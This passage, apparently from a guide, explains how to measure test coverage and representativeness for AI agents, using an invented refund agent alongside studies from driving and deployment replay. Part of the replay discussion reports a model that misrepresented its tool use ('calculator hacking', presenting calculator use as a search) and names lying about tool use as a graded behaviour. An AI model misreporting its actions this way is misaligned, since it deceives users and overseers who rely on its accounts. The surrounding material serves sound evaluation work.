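The full table would have had 55,296,000 combinations. The team put the intruder's vertical rate into a single bin because the intruder flew level in all the scenarios. It did the same for the previous advisory, which is meant to keep the advice consistent from moment to moment. That left 192,000 combinations.

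Two constraints then reduced the table further. The first removed encounters in which the aircraft were too far apart vertically to come into conflict in the time remaining. The team counted a vertical separation below 100 feet as a conflict, and the fastest possible closing rate was 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left before the closest approach, the largest relevant altitude difference is:

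h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

Six seconds before the closest approach, for instance, the limit is 420 feet. At about 26 seconds or more, the whole 1,500-foot range matters. The second constraint removed encounters where the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Together, the constraints cut the table by 60.2%.

The data came from the team's earlier simulations and contained 1.97 million rows:

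| | Before the constraints | After the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Combinations with data | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

Nearly two million rows covered only 6,455 combinations, an average of about 305 rows each. More than two-thirds of those combinations were in the part of the table that the constraints removed, so coverage fell even though the data stayed the same. Stefani and colleagues expected low coverage because nobody had designed the old scenarios for it. They consider the list of 74,415 missing combinations the useful result.

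Their claim that the constraints preserve every safety-relevant combination is harder to accept. Two aircraft that are moving apart can still collide if one of them reverses, and a wrong advisory could cause that reversal. A cautious team would keep such encounters in the table when the aircraft are close together. Because the earlier merging left only one bin for the intruder's vertical rate, even 100% coverage would give no evidence about intruders that climb or descend.

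Stefani and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and acknowledge other limits. A bin counts as covered after one scenario, which shows that someone tested the region but not that the system behaved correctly there. The method measures coverage of the inputs and not of the model's internal representation, where inputs that look different to an engineer may be close together. It gives all bins equal weight, so it can direct effort towards encounters that almost never happen. In the case study, the researchers did not merge similar parameters and assumed that every part of each range was equally critical, so two of the method's main tools for larger problems remain untried.

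An earlier project took a similar approach. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, published in April 2023, presents joint work with the aerospace company Collins on mathematical techniques for checking learned components. The test case was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. According to Stefani and colleagues, the ForMuLA report divides the ODD into subspaces and checks that each holds enough examples. The demonstration crossed only two categorical dimensions, mission pattern and operating environment, and the engineers judged the result by looking at a plot of the distribution. The report didn't specify how finely to divide the ODD.

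ForMuLA requires a sufficient number of examples in each subspace, while the later method requires only one data point. However, the later method uses a calculation instead of visual judgement and requires every remaining combination to be covered. A sound matrix should list every remaining combination and include enough examples of each.

Neither approach has yet worked on a complicated domain. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from Collins, Cofer (2023) expects fine-grained coverage of the inputs to be possible only for some low-complexity systems. He describes a simple ODD as a small number of sensor readings with known minimum and maximum values, which excludes images. Stefani and colleagues leave out purely categorical parameters with no natural order, and the refund agent's request types are parameters of this kind. The shop can still count its cells,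 but without an equation like the one for h_max, it can't calculate which ones to remove.

### Checking pairs and triples

The four extra dimensions considered earlier would give the refund agent 4,536 possible cells, more than the shop's 2,000 episodes could fill even with one episode per cell. But the number of possible pairs would rise only from 50 to 248, and the number of triples from 88 to 1,444.

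Combinatorial coverage takes advantage of this slower growth. The team chooses a small number t, usually two or three, and checks every combination of t values. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the measure as:

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations in the data, and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones. For the refund agent, CC² is 49/50 and CC³ is 80/88.

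The argument for checking only pairs or triples of conditions is that a failure may need only a few to coincide. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a poster by Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Virginia Tech, gives two examples from driving. In one, a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a combination of two conditions. In the other, sensors missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of three conditions, namely the car's shifting angle, the rain and the direction of the sun. A check of pairs would have missed the second failure, and two examples can't establish how many conditions a check needs to combine for a learned system.

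Fourteen well-chosen episodes are enough to include all 50 pairs for the refund agent, whereas filling every cell takes at least 56. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* describes how software can take a model of the domain and compute a compact set of test cases that covers the required combinations. But those fourteen episodes would leave 42 cells empty and miss at least 32 of the 88 triples. If a missing triple is dangerous, the team should add it by hand.

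*Systematic Training and Testing* also gives a measure for comparing two datasets, called set difference combinatorial coverage, which is the share of t-way combinations in one dataset that are missing from the other. Suppose the shop writes new test episodes that supply the missing pair but leaves the agent's training data unchanged at 49 pairs. One of the 50 test pairs, or 2%, is then missing from the training data. The measure ranges from 0, when the training data contain every combination in the test set, to 1, when they contain none.

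These measures record only whether a combination occurs. In ordinary software, a combination that triggers a fault often does so every time, so one test can be enough to find it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, point out that a learned model depends on repetition, so a combination that appears only once in the training data may not affect its behaviour. They therefore measured how often each combination appeared and studied what happened when some were much more common than others.

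In their pilot study, which used several standard learning algorithms and one public dataset, the imbalance sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it. Measures of how important each feature was to the model did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it. A team can therefore use a table of counts to decide where to test, but not to reliably predict how well the agent will do there.

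### Finding the most general gaps

Even a correct list of empty cells can be too long to use. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) shorten it by searching for the most general combinations that lack data. They write each combination as a pattern that fixes the values of some attributes and puts an X for each attribute that may take any value.

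Suppose a dataset has three yes-or-no attributes and five records: 010, 001, 000, 011 and 001. No record starts with 1, so nine patterns have no data. These are 1XX, where X can be either value, and the eight narrower patterns it covers, such as 1X0, 11X and 101. If the first digit recorded whether a tool had timed out, the team would only need to report that the data contain no episodes with a time-out.

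A pattern of this kind is a maximal uncovered pattern. It has fewer records than the required minimum, but replacing any one of its fixed values with an X gives a pattern that has enough. For the refund agent, with a minimum of one episode, the search would return two patterns:

- damaged item, in transit, X, X
- X, X, timing out, pressing

An expert would strike out the first as impossible. The second replaces 14 separate entries in the list of empty cells and suggests a common cause. Asudeh and colleagues insist on this expert review because the search cannot determine which combinations make sense.

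If a pattern has too few records, so does every more specific version of it, and the search uses this to save time. One algorithm starts with the most general patterns and works down, while another starts with full combinations and works up. A third works down until it finds a gap, then climbs to the most general form of that gap and ignores everything beneath it. None is guaranteed to be fast in every case, because the number of maximal patterns can grow exponentially.

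Such gaps are common in real data. Asudeh and colleagues examined records of 6,889 people from an investigation into criminal risk scores, using sex, age group, race and marital status. Each value of these attributes appeared in at least ten records, the minimum they set, but they still found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which were pairs of values. For example, only two people were widowed and Hispanic, and both had reoffended several times. A model trained on these data has almost nothing to learn from about other widowed Hispanic people.

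A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and a minimum of 50 records had several thousand maximal patterns. Only one was a single value, and fewer than 40 were pairs of values. A team with limited time can start with those, since each spans a large part of the table. But a gap's breadth is a poor guide to its danger, and a narrow gap that involves an irreversible payment may deserve attention first.

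### How many episodes a cell needs

For test data, the minimum depends on what the team wants to claim. Suppose the agent fails in a proportion p of all episodes in a cell. If the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation on the right is the rule of three, which works well once n reaches about 30.

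| Episodes, all without failure | Failure rate still possible (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Thirty episodes without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in ten. One failure in the 30 raises the upper bound to about 15%. A lower level of confidence requires fewer episodes. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing agents that learned by trial and error, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure support a limit of 5% at 90% confidence. It suggests adding episodes in stages, and only while the early results leave a realistic chance of meeting the limit. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, applies the rule of three to each cell separately and concludes that claiming damage in less than 1% of runs requires a few hundred runs per cell.

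For the refund agent, 30 episodes in each of the 56 cells would take 1,680 episodes. The shop already has more than that, but they are spread too unevenly across the cells. The 40 episodes with a time-out are divided among 14 cells, none of which can reach 30, and the totals in the invented table allow at most 18 of the 56 cells to reach that minimum. Raising the minimum from one episode to 30 therefore lowers coverage from 75% to 32% or less.

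At 300 episodes per cell, the shop would need 16,800 episodes. It could reasonably set a higher minimum where mistakes do more harm. Requiring 300 episodes in each of the 14 cells that combine a time-out with a pressing customer, and 30 in each of the other 42, would take 5,460.

With many cells, some will pass by luck. If the true failure rate were 10% in all 56 cells, we would still expect two or three of them to show no failures in 30 episodes. Picking out the clean cells afterwards and quoting the bound for each therefore overstates the evidence. The bound also assumes that the test episodes resemble those in real use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives bounds for agents that take many steps, warns against presenting such results as unconditional safety claims, because they depend on assumptions that the audits do not test.

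Training data need a different minimum, which is enough examples for the agent to learn the right behaviour. Asudeh and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of about 30 and tested it on the 100 Hispanic women in their crime dataset. They kept 20 for testing and trained a simple model on everyone outside the group, plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining women. With none included, the model was right for fewer than half of the test group. Adding more improved accuracy for this group, though the gains slowed at around 40. Accuracy on a random test set stayed at 76% throughout, so the overall score did not reveal the problem.

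That is weak support for a universal threshold of 30 or 40, because with only 20 people in the test group, one extra correct answer changes accuracy by five percentage points. Another result from the same study suggests that no universal threshold exists. When the researchers removed women in the "other races" category from training, accuracy for those women was 39%. When they removed men in that category instead, accuracy for those men was 59%. The researchers attribute the difference to the men's greater similarity to people who remained in the data. A refund agent might likewise need few examples of late deliveries that resemble ordinary ones, but many examples of a disputed charge that calls for a different procedure. A team can test how many examples a cell needs by adding them to one cell at a time and seeing where performance stops improving.

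### How a well-filled matrix can mislead

The easiest way to raise coverage is to widen the bins. If the shop merged ordinary and pressing customers into one value, its 56 cells would become 28, and the same 2,000 episodes would fill all of them, raising coverage from 75% to 100%.

Driving researchers have met the same problem. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, analysed more than 200,000 driving scenarios from German motorways, which they sorted into ten categories such as "cut-in in front". They also gave the scenarios 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Their main measure builds in a minimum count, n:

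Coverage(n) = [Σ min(n, N(L, C))] / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and the sum runs over every pairing of tag and category. The formula counts at most n scenarios per pairing, so a surplus of cars cruising in lane can't make up for a shortage of merging cars. Coverage was 100% at n = 10, but fell below that for some groups of tags at n = 100. The rarest pairing, a rightward lane change by another vehicle while the main car changed lane with a vehicle behind it, had 12 examples.

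De Gelder and colleagues also measured the share of recorded moments that belonged to at least one scenario. The ten categories covered about 75% of them, and adding an eleventh, for cars with no vehicle ahead, would have raised this to 100%. That category may be sensible, but they note that two very broad ones, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also give 100% while missing important details. A reviewer should therefore check how the categories are defined before looking at the percentage, and ask whether the agent performs equally well across the situations within each one.

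Wrong tags can make an empty cell look filled. De Gelder and colleagues warn that software can raise coverage of the recorded driving by detecting scenarios that did not occur. Rare cells are especially vulnerable because a single error can fill them. Suppose the shop's tagging software wrongly labels 5% of ordinary customers as pressing. Among the 40 time-out episodes in the invented table, it would produce two false pressing customers on average, with an 87% chance of at least one. Just one would raise pair coverage to 100% and remove the most important gap from the report. Someone should read the episodes in every sparsely filled cell, which is practical because these cells contain so few.

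Near-duplicates inflate the count within a cell. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes an instance (a specific task) from a sample (one attempt at it). Repeated attempts show how consistently the agent handles that task. The framework estimates performance over a whole scenario by averaging the pass rates of different tasks. If the shop makes 30 episodes by changing the names and order numbers in three conversations, and the agent treats the copies alike, the shop has only three independent tests. The bound on the failure rate is then 63% instead of 10%. A matrix should record the number of distinct tasks and the number of episodes in each cell.

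Some coverage measures are designed to require only one example. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after each change, defines tool coverage as the share of an agent's tools that the tests use at least once. If the tests use three of an agent's ten tools, its coverage is 0.30. The paper acknowledges that one trivial call counts as much as a wide variety of calls, and it adds a separate measure for the range of inputs. For the refund agent, one successful £5 refund would count the payment tool as covered, even if the tests included no time-outs or rejected requests, which is where every serious payment failure begins.

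Existing tests of agent software often check some outcomes of a decision but not all of them. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined places in an agent's surrounding code where the next step depends on the language model's output. Of the 165 that handled tool actions, the tests exercised at least one outcome in 101, but all outcomes in only 63. In the other 38, the tests might confirm, for example, that the software accepts a valid refund instruction without checking that it rejects an invalid one. Tool handling had the highest rate of full coverage of the component types compared.

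## Comparing the data with real operation

A filled matrix shows that the shop has data for each combination of conditions, but not that the proportions are right. To check the proportions, the team needs an estimate of how often each situation occurs in real use, called the reference distribution. Every source for this estimate leaves out some situations or overcounts others.

### Evidence from before release

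Records of earlier human work are usually the first source. They are inexpensive and may go back years, long enough to include Christmas rushes and postal strikes. But they cover only the cases the old process sent to the chat channel, and they show how customers write to people. Customers who expect a machine may write less, or tell a lie they would not tell a clerk.

In shadow running, the agent receives live messages and proposes actions, but clerks still do the work. The team sees current requests in their true proportions and can compare the agent's choices with the clerks'. The evidence is weaker after the first step because customers respond to what the clerk did. If the agent would have asked for a photograph but the clerk paid without one, the team doesn't learn how the customer would have answered the agent.

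A pilot lets the agent act for some customers. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents unrelated to the design method of the same name, describes giving a new agent part of the live traffic while the existing one handles the rest. Because both run in the same period, a sale or a strike affects both. The main measure is customer satisfaction. The researchers treat how often the agent passes customers to staff as a secondary signal, since a handover can be the correct outcome.

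Unlike shadow running, a pilot shows how customers respond to what the agent does. The customers in the pilot resemble the shop's other customers only if the shop assigns them at random. A pilot limited to volunteers or to orders under £50 would make the agent's work look easier than it is, and one that ran in October would include no Christmas returns.

A team that has one version of an agent in use can replay its conversations with the next version. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method. Researchers take a recent conversation, remove the old model's answer and let the new model answer instead. Automated graders then count 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, to forecast how often each will occur in real use. After release, the researchers check these forecasts by running the same graders on real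 traffic. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

Even this reference leaves a lot out. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees' own use and, for technical reasons, every conversation with a file attached. If a shop excluded conversations with attachments from its refund agent's data, it would leave out every damage claim with a photograph.

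Their worst forecast for the model GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment. That environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the changed mix of conversations would have produced a worst error of about 2.5-fold.

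This result matters for any agent that uses tools. If a shop replayed exactly the right mix of customer messages against a payment system that never times out, it would still miss the double refunds that timeouts can cause.

Simulated customers have the same weakness. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) tests an agent that handles card deliveries. The researchers used 4,000 real conversations to set up their simulated users and kept another 4,000 for testing, 1,000 from each of four versions of the agent. They used four diagnostics to compare the test conversations with 250 simulated ones per version. The diagnostics measure how the conversations differ, but they do not show that the simulated systems behind the agent behave like the real ones.

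A team with no archive of its own might use public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024, and compared the results with OpenAI's private traffic. For three recent models, the estimated rates of bad behaviour were within about a factor of three of the real ones on average. But in the six categories most closely connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages. Such data may be a fair guide to how politely a refund agent will answer without reliably showing what it will do when a payment stalls.

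### How logs misstate real use

After release, the shop has logs of the cases the agent handled. These are the best evidence about ordinary work, but they include only the cases that the shop routed to the agent. If a fraud filter sends suspicious accounts straight to a clerk, the logs will contain very few thieves. A manager might conclude from the logs that theft is too rare to justify the filter. If the filter were removed, the agent would receive the suspicious accounts that are missing from the logs.

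The agent's decisions also change who comes back. Customers it refuses may phone next time or shop elsewhere, while a thief it pays has a reason to return with another stolen account. OpenAI says that releasing any model changes what people send it, especially when they adapt to its new abilities.

The choice of period is therefore a compromise, because several years of logs cover the seasons, but last month's logs are closer to the situations the next version will face. Williams and colleagues first used data from a long period and later concluded that recent data might have been better. They found that, for the median category, rates of bad behaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and the next. They note that changes to the models' standing instructions during the same period make this comparison uncertain.

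Use of a growing service changes even faster. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of work by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, became shorter after mid-January, and that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the decline may be partly due to a larger and more varied group of users, and to people returning from holiday to more tightly defined tasks.

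The choice of what to count can also distort the proportions. Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls from its customers' agents, and it warns that this over-represents work with many steps. Suppose disputed charges make up 10% of the shop's conversations and take 12 tool calls each, while all other requests take three. Disputed charges would then account for 31% of tool calls, so the shop should sample whole episodes for the refund agent.

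Privacy protection removes rare situations in particular. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying conversations without exposing what any one person wrote. The system groups similar conversations into clusters and discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on the system, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster too small to keep. At that threshold, a situation that occurs once in 2,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in a log of 50,000 and be dropped from the report. The shop can reduce this loss by counting the known hazards separately, since a tally of time-outs with insistent customers doesn't need to contain anyone's words.

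### Measuring the size of a mismatch

Once the team has a reference, it can choose a measure to suit the data and the question:

| Measure | Suitable data | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | Categories | The size of the mismatch |
| Population stability index | Categories, or numbers sorted into bins | The size, with extra weight on large relative changes |
| Chi-squared test | Categories | Whether chance could explain the mismatch |
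| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | One numerical quantity | The largest cumulative gap, and whether chance could explain it |
| Trained classifier | Many dimensions at once, or free text | Whether the two datasets can be told apart |

Suppose the shop assembles a new test set and later compares it with several months of real use. All the figures are invented:

| Request | Share of test data | Share of real use | Agent's success rate |
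|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 40% | 25% | 98% |
| Change of mind | 30% | 30% | 96% |
| Price complaint | 15% | 20% | 94% |
| Damaged item | 10% | 15% | 90% |
| Disputed charge | 5% | 10% | 70% |

Total variation distance adds up the differences between the shares and halves the result, with q(s) for the test data and p(s) for real use as before:

Total variation distance = ½ Σ |q(s) − p(s)| = ½ (15 + 0 + 5 + 5 + 5) = 15%

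The shop would have to replace 15% of its test episodes with other request types to match the proportions in real use. Late deliveries are the easiest requests and the test set has too many of them, so the test score is too high. Overall success is 94.6% on the test data but 92.6% in real use. The failure rate is more than a third higher in real use, at 7.4% compared with 5.4%, although the agent handles each type of request equally well in both.

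If the success rate within each category stays the same, the average can't change by more than the distance multiplied by the gap between the best and worst success rates. Here that is 15% of 28 points, or 4.2 points. The shop can calculate this limit from the size of a suspected mismatch, before it knows which requests will become more common.

Banks use the population stability index to check whether people who apply for credit still resemble those on whom they built a scoring model. The formula is:

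Population stability index = Σ [p(s) − q(s)] · ln[p(s) / q(s)]

For the refund agent, the result is about 0.14. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual interpretation, in which an index below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial change. The shop's result therefore counts as a small change, even though failures have risen by more than a third. These bands come from banking custom and do not reflect how well the agent performs in each category.

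The index gives more weight to relative change. Price complaints, damaged items and disputed charges each grew by five percentage points, but disputed charges doubled, so they add 0.035 to the index while price complaints add only 0.014. If a category is missing from the test data, the formula divides by zero. Some teams avoid this by merging the empty category with another or adding a small number to it, which can hide a coverage gap. Total variation distance can still be calculated when a category is missing, but it barely changes if that category is rare.

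For a numerical quantity such as order value, sorting the data into bins throws information away. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic instead compares cumulative shares and takes the largest gap:

D = max over x of |F_test(x) − F_use(x)|

F(x) is the share of orders worth x or less. If 80% of test orders but 62% of real ones are worth £50 or less, and this is the largest gap at any value, D is 0.18. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes this as a general-purpose test that works best with samples of moderate size.

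The statistic also works on an AI system's outputs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses it to compare a safety classifier's scores on recent inputs with a fixed set of earlier scores. Keeping the earlier set fixed prevents gradual changes from entering the reference. D can be small even when there is a problem among the largest orders. If the share of orders over £500 doubled from 1% to 2%, the gap at £500 would be only 0.01, even though refunds on those orders need a clerk's approval.

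### Why significance is not size

A significance test answers a narrower question than a distance does. It shows whether chance could plausibly have produced a difference at least as large as the one observed. For n test episodes, and treating the shares in real use as exact, the chi-squared statistic is:

χ² = n · Σ [q(s) − p(s)]² / p(s)

With five categories, a statistic above 9.49 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For the refund agent's shares, the statistic is 0.144 × n, where n is the number of episodes in the test set. It is 8.7 for a test set of 60 episodes, which is not significant, and 86.5 for a test set of 600 with identical shares, which is far above the threshold. The mismatch and its effect on the agent's score are the same in both test sets.

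With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Suppose a test set of a million episodes had the right share of every situation, except that the share of late deliveries was 0.3 percentage points too high and the share of changes of mind 0.3 points too low. The statistic would be 66, but the total variation distance would be only 0.3%, and overall success would change by less than a hundredth of a point.

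Fixed limits on the stability index have the opposite fault. According to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), they trigger a new model too often when samples are small and too rarely when samples are large. If the shop draws two samples of 50 episodes from the same population and sorts them into five categories, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.16, which is already in the "small change" band. With two samples of 10,000, the index would rarely exceed 0.002 by chance, so an index of 0.05 would be clear evidence of change but still below the first limit. The paper proposes an alternative based on the chi-squared statistic.

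The statistical significance and size of a mismatch don't show whether it is harmful. *Failing Loudly* (2018), an early comparison of methods for finding mismatches, separates three tasks: detecting a mismatch from as few examples as possible, identifying the examples that are typical of it, and judging whether it is harmful. If the shop knows the agent's success rate for each type of request, it can judge the harm directly, as in the table above.

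For classifiers, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) offers a partial substitute for labels when nobody has yet marked the new cases as right or wrong. The method trains extra models to agree with the existing one on its original training data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. If disagreement is much easier to achieve on the new data, the original training did not settle the right answers there. The existing model may still be correct, so the method identifies only potential harm.

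All of these comparisons use only the inputs, so they can't detect a change in the correct response. If the shop cuts its returns period from 60 days to 30, customers may send the same messages in the same proportions. Every distance will then be zero, even though the agent's old answers to some of those messages are now wrong. Statisticians call this change in the correct response concept drift, and a change in the inputs alone covariate shift.

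### Comparing combinations

Matching each dimension separately does not match the combinations. In the earlier invented example, customers are more likely to press the agent when a payment stalls. A test set could match the share of time-outs and the share of pressing customers and still be wrong:

| | Test data | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Tool times out | 2% | 2% |
| Customer presses | 10% | 10% |
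| Both together | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The most dangerous combination is four times as common in real use as in the test data. Comparing the two dimensions separately would show no difference, and the total variation distance over all four combinations is only 1.2%. A team should therefore compare the frequency of each serious hazard directly rather than rely on a single overall distance.

Chance differences also grow with the number of cells. If all 56 possible cells of the refund agent's matrix were equally common, two samples of 500 episodes from the same source would differ by about 19% on average. The team can find its baseline, the distance that chance usually produces, by pooling its test and real episodes, repeatedly splitting the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measuring the distance between the groups each time.

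A trained classifier can compare test and real episodes without using cells. The team labels each episode "test" or "real", trains a model to predict the label, and measures its accuracy on episodes it wasn't trained on. With equal numbers of each, a model that can't tell them apart will be right about half the time. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) credits the use of such classifiers as a statistical test to Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2017).

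The best possible accuracy for a classifier that separates test episodes from real ones is 50% plus half the total variation distance. For the refund agent's five request types, that is 57.5%. A classifier could reach this by guessing "test" for late deliveries and "real" for price complaints, damaged items and disputed charges. If it also received the messages, tool results and order details, it could detect differences in combinations and wording that nobody had listed as dimensions. The team can then read the real episodes that the classifier classifies as real with the highest confidence, since these show what the test data lack.

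Williams and colleagues used a similar test to improve their simulation of tools for coding agents. They could not let an unreleased model act on live systems, so a second language model simulated the tools' responses. Another model then compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, very close to the 50% expected from guessing.

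The test has two weaknesses. A classifier may succeed for an irrelevant reason, such as order numbers that all start with "TEST". It may also fail because it is too weak, or because the difference is too rare to affect its accuracy. Even perfect recognition of the time-out combination in the table above would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### When the real frequencies are uncertain

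The discussion so far has treated the shares in real use as known. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues at the University of Warwick, instead estimates them by combining prior belief with observed counts. The paper compares a suite of driving scenarios with real driving conditions.

The method first sorts conditions into categories, such as "rainy, urban, night". For each category, an analyst states an expected share, y, from traffic surveys, weather records or expert opinion. The analyst also chooses a prior strength, n₀, which is the number of observations that this belief should be worth. If k of n observed cases fall into the category, the estimated share is:

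Estimated share = (n₀ · y + k) / (n₀ + n)

Nobody can say exactly how strong the prior belief should be, so the analyst uses a range of values for n₀. Each value gives different estimated shares, and so a different total variation distance from the suite, which makes the result an interval. The researchers also calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two.

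In an invented example, the shop expects 10% of requests to be disputed charges and gives this belief the weight of 5 to 20 conversations. In a pilot with 40 conversations, eight are disputed charges. The estimated share is then 18.9% with a weight of 5 and 16.7% with a weight of 20. With 80 disputed charges in 400 conversations, the estimates would be 19.9% and 19.5%, because the data would outweigh the prior belief.

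These ranges reflect only uncertainty about the prior. Eight cases in 40 are compatible with a true share of about 10% to 35%, so the range of 16.7% to 18.9% understates the shop's full uncertainty. The Warwick calculation has the same limitation because it measures the distance to the average estimate for each prior strength.

In the paper's numerical example, five conditions have two values each: clear or adverse weather, motorway or urban road, day or night, light or heavy traffic, and low or high speed. They form 32 combinations. Weather and speed vary with the type of road, and traffic varies with the time of day.

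The researchers generated a suite of 1,600 synthetic scenarios and deliberately gave the harder conditions extra weight. For example, they multiplied the weight of adverse weather by 1.4 and of urban roads by 1.3. They report these distances between the suite and the estimated real frequencies:

| Prior strength | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.0023 |
| 20 | 0.0045 |

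From these figures, they conclude that the suite is highly representative, with a mismatch below 0.5%.

The example does not support that conclusion. The paper assumes that 30% of real driving takes place in adverse weather, but its weights raise the figure in the suite to about 38%. Across all 32 combinations, the suite differs from the assumed frequencies by about 11%. The paper reports no separate sample of real driving that could have moved the estimate so close to the suite. The three distances also grow almost exactly in proportion to n₀ / (1,600 + n₀), as they would if the "observed" counts came from the suite's own 1,600 scenarios and the calculation therefore compared the suite mostly with itself.

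The method remains useful if the counts come from an independent source. The researchers acknowledge that a test suite and the estimate of real conditions often come from the same limited data, which can hide biases they share, and plan to address this in later work. A refund team that drew both its test set and its reference from the chat archive would likewise find a distance close to zero, because both would share the archive's biases.

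### Testing rare dangers without distorting the average

The Warwick suite was designed to include more dangerous conditions than ordinary driving does. Most safety tests involve the same conflict between matching real use and covering its rare situations.

If a situation occurs once in 2,000 episodes, a random sample of 5,000 episodes will contain two or three cases on average, with about an 8% chance of containing none. A sample would need about 60,000 episodes to contain 30 cases on average.

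Even very large companies reach this limit. OpenAI reports that its replay method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that, in 100,000 conversations, a behaviour needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

To get enough dangerous episodes, the team can oversample them by dividing real use into groups and drawing more from the dangerous groups than their frequency would justify. *CARGO* (2026) did this with an agent for technical support in large organisations. The researchers drew 400 real runs, grouped by what the user wanted and the type of response, among other things. They took extra runs in which the agent's planning had failed or its search for information had given doubtful results, and they set a minimum of 150 runs about specific cases, work orders or equipment.

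An oversampled test set gives the wrong average unless the team corrects for it. The correction gives each episode a weight equal to its group's share of real use divided by its share of the test set, p(s)/q(s). Suppose the shop runs 1,000 test episodes, 300 of them with a time-out and a pressing customer (invented figures):

| | Time-out and pressing | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 0.8% | 99.2% |
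| Test episodes | 300 | 700 |
| Failures | 45 (15%) | 35 (5%) |
| Weight of each episode | 0.027 | 1.42 |

Without weights, the failure rate is 80 in 1,000, or 8%. With weights, it is 5.1%, which is the estimate for real use. The standard error of this estimate, a measure of its chance variation, is about 0.8 percentage points, only slightly more than the 0.7 for a purely random sample of the same size. But the random sample would contain only about eight episodes with both a time-out and a pressing customer, too few to distinguish a 15% failure rate from 5%.

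Reweighting works only if the episodes within each group are a fair sample of that group. If the shop filled its 300 places with the angriest customers it could find, reweighting would not correct the 15% failure rate. Reweighting also cannot make up for a group with no episodes. An error in a group's share of real use has a proportionally smaller effect on the overall failure rate than on the number of failures in that group. If time-outs with pressing customers made up 2% of real use instead of 0.8%, the overall estimate would rise only from 5.1% to 5.2%, but failures in these conversations would rise from 120 to 300 in every 100,000 conversations.

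Some dangers have no stable frequency. Thieves adapt, so fraud's share of last month's cases is a poor basis for weighting it next month. The shop can keep these cases in a separate hazard set, with a pass mark for each hazard, and estimate average performance from a random sample of recent episodes. OpenAI similarly uses replayed conversations to estimate how often common problems will occur, and targeted tests for rare but severe risks.

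A hazard set is a poor guide to how often problems occur, because its makers choose the cases for their difficulty. Williams and colleagues compared replay with a set of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, a kind of bad behaviour became more or less frequent by a factor of at least 1.5 after a new release. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the difficult prompts did so in 7, about as well as a coin toss.

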